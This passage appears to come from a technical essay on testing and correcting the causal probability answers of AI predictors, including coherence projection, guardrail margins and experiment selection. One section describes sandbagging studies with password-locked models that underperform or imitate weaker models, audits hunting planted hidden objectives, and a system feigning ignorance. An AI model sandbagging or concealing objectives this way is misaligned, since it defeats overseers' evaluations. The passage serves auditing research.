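In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made more of an agent's moves random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. Similarly, a guardrail error that many random mistakes would produce is weak evidence of a goal.

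The score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator uses to define the goal. Any fully predictable system gets the highest score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs, so a useful goal has to concern consequences, such as the number of patients harmed. A low score may mean only that the evaluator chose the wrong consequence. The calculation also requires running alternative policies in the environment, which is difficult in a hospital.

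Swapping which outcome is harmful should leave the problem equally difficult, because a swap that makes it harder also changes the approximation error. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it is incapable, not because it lacks the goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, then reflected or rotated the grids or exchanged start and finish. None of these changes affects the difficulty, and none made a significant difference to the model's performance.

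The same experiments produced a likely false positive. When Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door to open, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. A measure that included "collect keys" as a possible goal would detect some goal-directedness here, but a learned association between keys and progress seems at least as likely an explanation. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examine the model's internal activity.

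### Planting a distortion and trying to find it

Researchers can check how reliable these tests are by planting distortions in some systems and having people test them without knowing which ones were altered. The closest example is the sandbagging study by Taylor and colleagues, in which one team prepared five models. Some did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, while others performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training them, and then another 80 with training allowed. It got most of the models wrong in both rounds. Looking at behaviour was particularly unreliable when a model had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which is closely parallel to a predictor whose distortion imitates approximation error.

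Other attempts have gone better. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours, reports that in an earlier study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models and tested its method on the seven AuditBench models that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. It reports success on all seven. Researchers who plant a distortion should therefore confirm that it is present before they conclude that a test failed to detect it.

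The corresponding experiment for causal answers still seems to be missing, so I propose one here. Researchers would train one GFlowNet to completion on a reward tilted against harm, R(G) · e^(−λh). They would train another on the correct reward but stop early, when it is at the same total variation distance from the exact posterior, say 0.1. With five variables, they could measure both distances exactly. The test needs more than two possible graphs, because with only two, samplers that err in the same direction by the same distance are identical.

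The undertrained networks should also understate harm as much, on average, as the tilted ones. Otherwise, the evaluators could succeed just by looking for low harm estimates. The researchers could train many networks, stop them early and keep those whose average understatement matches that of the tilted networks.

A coin toss would decide which kind of network the evaluators receive each time. They would first see only its answers to do-queries. Later they could train it further, but only with its own reward, since the correct reward would repair both kinds. Evaluators who guessed on 20 networks would classify 15 or more correctly about 2% of the time. The scoring could follow *Distill to Detect* (2026), which gives an investigator credit only for naming the specific hidden preference, not for reporting that a model "seems biased".

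The experiment would show how often each test detects a tilt of known size and how often it misclassifies an undertrained network as tilted. It would be less informative about goals that arise by themselves, because the tilted sampler would have no goal of its own, only a reward that reflects someone else's. To try the tests that change the harm or the stated use, researchers would need a network that receives this information as an input and has learned a different tilt for each version. Taylor and colleagues also caution that distortions planted by direct training may be harder to detect than those that arise by accident.

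### What answers alone cannot settle

A stable inductive bias can look the same as a fixed tilt. Suppose an architecture favours sparse graphs, and this preference lowers the weights of harmful graphs by the same factors as a deliberate tilt would. Both systems then give the same answer to every question. Neither responds to the stakes, and the error recurs with every new seed. They differ in how they came about, so an evaluator would have to inspect the reward, the data and the code to tell them apart.

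Distortion can also occur outside the tested cases. If a system distorts one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions will miss it about 90% of the time. The system might also distort answers only in situations that no test reproduces, such as a decision affecting millions of people. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

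Behaviour also cannot show that a system's professed ignorance is real. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a system can tell two situations apart, claim that it can't, and behave exactly like a system that really can't. If a system instead claims to distinguish situations that look the same to it, an evaluator can refute the claim by testing it. A predictor that recognises a dangerous intervention but gives it the same low risk as a safe one could therefore be indistinguishable from one that never learned the difference.

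Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this limit for the Scientist AI. Consequence-invariance is in effect an idealised swap test that rearranges the whole future instead of changing one label. To catch a violation, an evaluator would have to find a rearrangement that moves the relevant events but preserves all the prior probabilities. They therefore describe the property as a specification rather than a practical black-box test, because consequence-invariance in training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". They believe, however, that designers could choose a training objective that has the property by definition.

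## How can incoherent causal answers be corrected?

Suppose a system gives the doctor 0.75 for P(y=1 | do(x=1)) and 0.72 for P(x=1 | do(y=1)), which add up to 1.47. If A and B are the only possible graphs, the answers should add up to 1.3, so at least one is wrong by 0.085 or more. The mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong, but an evaluator can reduce the total error without knowing which.

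### Projection

Projection replaces the whole table of answers with the nearest table that some posterior over the candidate graphs produces. For the doctor, these tables lie on the line from graph A's answers (0.8, 0.5) to graph B's (0.5, 0.8). The point on this line nearest to (0.75, 0.72) is (0.665, 0.635), given by weights of 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B. With more graphs, a standard quadratic program finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared changes.

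The corrected table is never further from the exact posterior's than the raw one, provided that the exact posterior is a mixture of the candidates. To prove this, let q be the raw table, p the corrected one and t the exact one. Any point on the line from p to t is also a mixture of candidates, so it cannot be nearer to q than p is. For a point a fraction s of the way along,

|q − p − s(t − p)|² ≥ |q − p|²

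Expanding the left side and dividing by s gives

2(q − p)·(t − p) ≤ s|t − p|²

This holds for every positive s, however small, so the product on the left cannot be positive. Therefore

|q − t|² = |q − p|² + |p − t|² − 2(q − p)·(t − p) ≥ |q − p|² + |p − t|²

The squared error thus falls by at least the square of the correction. In the doctor's case, it falls from 0.0149 to 0.00045.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the same result for a wider family of distances. They use it to show that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that the nearest coherent forecast is one of these if the distance matches the scoring rule. For do-queries about different patients, correction improves the score only on average.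 If both patients develop the condition, the raw answers 0.75 and 0.72 score better than the corrected ones. But the expected squared-error score improves by about 0.014 under either graph A or graph B.

Projection can still make a single answer worse. If the raw answers are 0.68 and 0.72, the first is exactly right, but projection changes them to 0.63 and 0.67. A guardrail that blocks do(x=1) above a predicted harm of 0.65 would then allow an intervention that it should block. Using the higher of the raw and corrected values would avoid this, but it would also block some interventions unnecessarily. Projection also doesn't correct coherent errors. The tilted answers of 0.58 and 0.72 already add up to 1.3, so projection doesn't change them.

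If the candidate list is wrong, projection can make the answers less accurate. Suppose a hidden common cause explains the whole correlation, so that both exact answers are 0.5, and the system answers 0.52 and 0.54. An evaluator who allows only graphs A and B would change these to 0.64 and 0.66, almost five times as far from the exact answers. The added error cannot exceed the distance from the exact table to the nearest mixture of candidates, which is 0.21 here.

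A broader set of candidates is safer but corrects the answers less. The table shows how this affects the original answers when the exact answers are 0.68 and 0.62.

| Models the evaluator allows | Corrected answers | Distance from the exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.75 and 0.72 | 0.122 |
| Any acyclic graph, any hidden causes | 0.715 and 0.685 | 0.074 |
| A and B, with or without a hidden common cause | 0.665 and 0.635 | 0.021 |

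The second row uses only the rule that the two answers add up to at most 1.4, so it needs no list of graphs. The third needs every candidate graph's answer to every question, which is impractical for more than a few variables. The evaluator should store the fitted weights and use them for later questions. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the answer for P(y=1 | do(x=0)) is 0.335, close to the exact 0.32. But with many graphs and few questions, different sets of weights can give the same corrected table and still give different answers to the next question.

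It is unclear how much projection would improve accuracy in practice. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that stock returns would fall in various ranges. They measured how far at least one answer would have to move to make the set coherent. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' mean squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although much of that error comes from the randomness of returns, which no correction can remove. Their measure depends only on the largest change, and the guarantee proved above does not apply to corrections that minimise it.

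### Shared graphs and training penalties

A system that samples graphs can use one batch for every question or, if it has already drawn separate batches, pool them. In the earlier example, graph A made up 63 of the 100 graphs in one batch and 55 in the other, and the answers were 0.689 and 0.635. Pooling gives A a weight of 0.59 and changes the answers to 0.677 and 0.623, as projection would. Pooling requires only storage, but the system can no longer tailor its sampling to each question.

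An end-to-end predictor has no graphs to share. Its developers could instead add a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss, such as

λ · [P(y=1 | do(x=1)) + P(x=1 | do(y=1)) − 1.3]²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty would separate the two networks in the earlier example, whose losses were almost equal. With λ = 1, it adds nothing to the loss of the one that answers 0.65 and 0.65, and 0.0036 to the loss of the one that answers 0.71 and 0.65.

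The penalty is zero for the exact posterior, so an ideal network would still learn it. For a network with limited capacity, coherence may be easier to learn than accuracy. For example, the network could always answer 0.65 and 0.65, even after a success under do(x=1), when the answers should be 0.712 and 0.588. Each training step also takes more computation, because checking one relation requires several answers. To check the law of total probability for a hidden fact with K possible states, Potash needed 1 + 2K answers, or five for a yes-or-no fact.

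The Scientist AI's objective is meant to penalise inconsistencies among the probabilities of unobserved statements. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would penalise misleading explanations, because an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would break the rules of probability somewhere, but they report no experiment on this. The closest evidence comes from *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), which obtained coherent probabilities from models' internal representations by imposing the axioms of probability. This supports penalties in training only indirectly, because it concerns reading probabilities out of a model.

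Prompts are easier to change, but the effects are hard to predict. Andrews and Sarkar found that giving GPT-OSS-120B a summary of how often past returns fell in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but instructing it to start from those frequencies and then apply judgment made them much less coherent.

### Averaging over explanations at question time

The Scientist AI could also correct its answers when someone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent" and intend averaging over the Explainer's sets of statements to improve them. This helps only if the Predictor is more accurate on the parts than on the whole.

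Replacing a current language model's direct answer with its weighted average over the states of a hidden fact often doesn't improve accuracy. In Potash's tests, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the average and the direct answer disagreed strongly, the average was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

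Asking a question in several wordings and averaging the answers removes only some of the inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on a single wording, and rewording the question changed their inconsistencies by about the same amount. GLM's inconsistencies mostly scattered around zero, so averaging should reduce them. Gemini's scattered around values other than zero, so part of its incoherence would remain after averaging. That part also differed from item to item, so no fixed adjustment would correct it.

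None of these models was trained on the Scientist AI's objective, so a trained Predictor might do better. But it would also face a harder task, because Potash's questions covered every state of one hidden fact, whereas the Explainer has to choose a few statements from an enormous number. If the Explainer chooses different statements for two related questions, the averages may still conflict.

### Margins and abstention

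A guardrail can account for any error that remains. Bengio and colleagues show that if a system's answer is within δ of the exact posterior's with probability 1 − β, the guardrail can add δ to the answer before comparing it with its limit. With a limit of 0.6 and a δ of 0.05, the guardrail would allow an intervention only if the predicted harm is below 0.55.

The difficulty is finding δ. Incoherence gives only a minimum. For example, answers of 0.75 and 0.72 imply an error of at least 0.085, but the actual errors are 0.07 and 0.10. The tilted answers are coherent and still off by 0.10. Bengio and colleagues say that more computation would reduce δ, but they leave estimating it to future work.

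A small β also protects less when an agent chooses among many actions. If β is 0.01 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 proposed actions has an error above δ is 63%. An agent that seeks low predicted harm is likely to choose that action if the error understates the harm.

A system can also decline to answer instead of widening the margin. A useful signal for when to decline is disagreement between its direct answer and its average over explanations, which can be measured without knowing the truth. In Potash's data, these two answers differed strongly for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 25 of 130 questions, and dropping those questions would lower its average error from 0.73 to about 0.50 in log-odds. Claude Haiku 5.5 would drop 32 questions, lowering its error from 0.50 to 0.37. GPT-6.1 Sol would drop only two, which would barely reduce its average error of 0.34, so this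 check would miss most of its error.

### Keeping the raw answers

Correcting incoherent answers removes evidence of the original error. The raw answers 0.75 and 0.72 show that something is wrong, but the corrected answers 0.665 and 0.635 pass every coherence test on those two questions. An auditor who sees only the corrected table cannot tell how wrong the raw answers were. The system should therefore record its raw answers, and auditors should test them before they are corrected. The size and direction of each correction are also worth recording, especially if the corrections keep raising the predicted harm of the same kind of action.

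A training penalty is harder to audit because it leaves no uncorrected answers to inspect. Developers could reserve some relations for audits by leaving them out of the penalty. For example, they could penalise mismatches between do(x=1) and do(y=1) but not the failure to update correctly after a success. Auditors can also ask new questions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding questions to a set can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it, so a system that is coherent on one list may be incoherent on a longer one.

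### Experiments until the surviving models agree

All of these methods leave the doctor unsure whether X causes Y, which an experiment can settle. Interventional Separation Selection, a method from Khanzadeh and colleagues, searches for the cheapest intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results. It discards the candidates that the result contradicts, and repeats this until no intervention within a chosen cost limit can distinguish between the rest.

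If the true model is on the list, the procedure never removes it, because its predictions are correct. When the procedure stops, all the remaining models therefore agree with the true model for every intervention up to that cost. Each round removes at least one model, so a list of n models needs at most n − 1 interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no amount of observational data can provide this guarantee if some of the relevant cases never appear in the data.

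Because the surviving models agree on the certified questions, their weights don't affect the answers. Errors in those weights, whether from a faulty sampler or a deliberate tilt, would be harmless for these questions as long as the system uses only the surviving models.

In the main experiment, each image contained three coloured digits. One of them pointed to a digit, and a network had to decide whether that digit was large. Colour and size went together in the original images, so those images could not show which of the two a network used. Each intervention recoloured a digit or swapped it for another. Certifying a network's behaviour took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. Random interventions with the same stopping rule had a total cost of 33.9. On the images where the true model was among the candidate models, all 1,728 runs gave a correct certificate.

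The procedure can rerun the same image with one change, but a doctor cannot do this with a patient and would have to compare success rates in trials. With 100 patients, the observed rate falls within 0.1 of the true rate about 95% of the time, so one trial of do(x=1) would usually distinguish graph A, where the true rate is 0.8, from graph B, where it is 0.5. If the candidates also include graph C, where only a hidden common cause links x and y, a rate near 0.5 fits both B and C, and a trial of do(y=1) can distinguish them.

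A rate near 0.8 leaves only graph A, so the procedure stops. But suppose the true model is not on the list, and X causes Y while a hidden factor affects both. Given the patient records and a rate of 0.8 under do(x=1), the rate under do(x=0) could still be 0.5, whereas graph A predicts 0.2. In that case the certificate would be wrong, and the procedure would not call for another trial because there would be no other candidate to disagree with graph A.

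Khanzadeh and colleagues saw this failure in the networks that bypassed an internal unit. When the interventions included setting that unit directly and the cost limit was 1, 97% of the runs ended with a void certificate. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of these certificates. Random checks can do this because they also test predictions on which all the candidates agree. If a certificate is wrong for 5% of the permitted interventions, it takes about 60 random checks to expose it with 95% probability.

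### Adding models that are not on the list

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) addresses the incomplete list by having a language model propose new candidates when even the best one predicts badly. The system weights the candidates by how well they explain the data and chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which it approximates by how much their predictions differ. In the doctor's case, one patient under do(x=1) would provide 0.071 bits on average, and one under do(y=1) would provide 0.069, out of the 0.97 bits needed to settle the choice between A and B. Another patient record would provide no information about that choice.

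Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, diabetic patients and neurons. It needed fewer experiments than the alternatives he tried to predict the results of new interventions. For the reactions, it started with three measurements and chose 22 more. In one run, the existing models fitted badly after 15 measurements, and a newly proposed law sharply reduced the error. In another case, the system had settled on the wrong form of law after 15 measurements, and its error was more than twice the passing limit.

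A poor fit can reveal that a model is missing, but only if an experiment produces that poor fit. In the doctor's case, a trial of do(x=0) would expose the missing hidden factor, but once graph A has nearly all the weight, that trial has little expected information gain. Murphy's system therefore has the same weakness as the certificates, and in both cases some experiments should be chosen at random.

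The Scientist AI's Predictor would not run experiments itself, so Bengio and colleagues would leave information gathering to people or the Scaffold. The Predictor could then use the results as context for the current question. For any part of the system that learns to choose tools, success should mean a better prediction, not an effect on the world.
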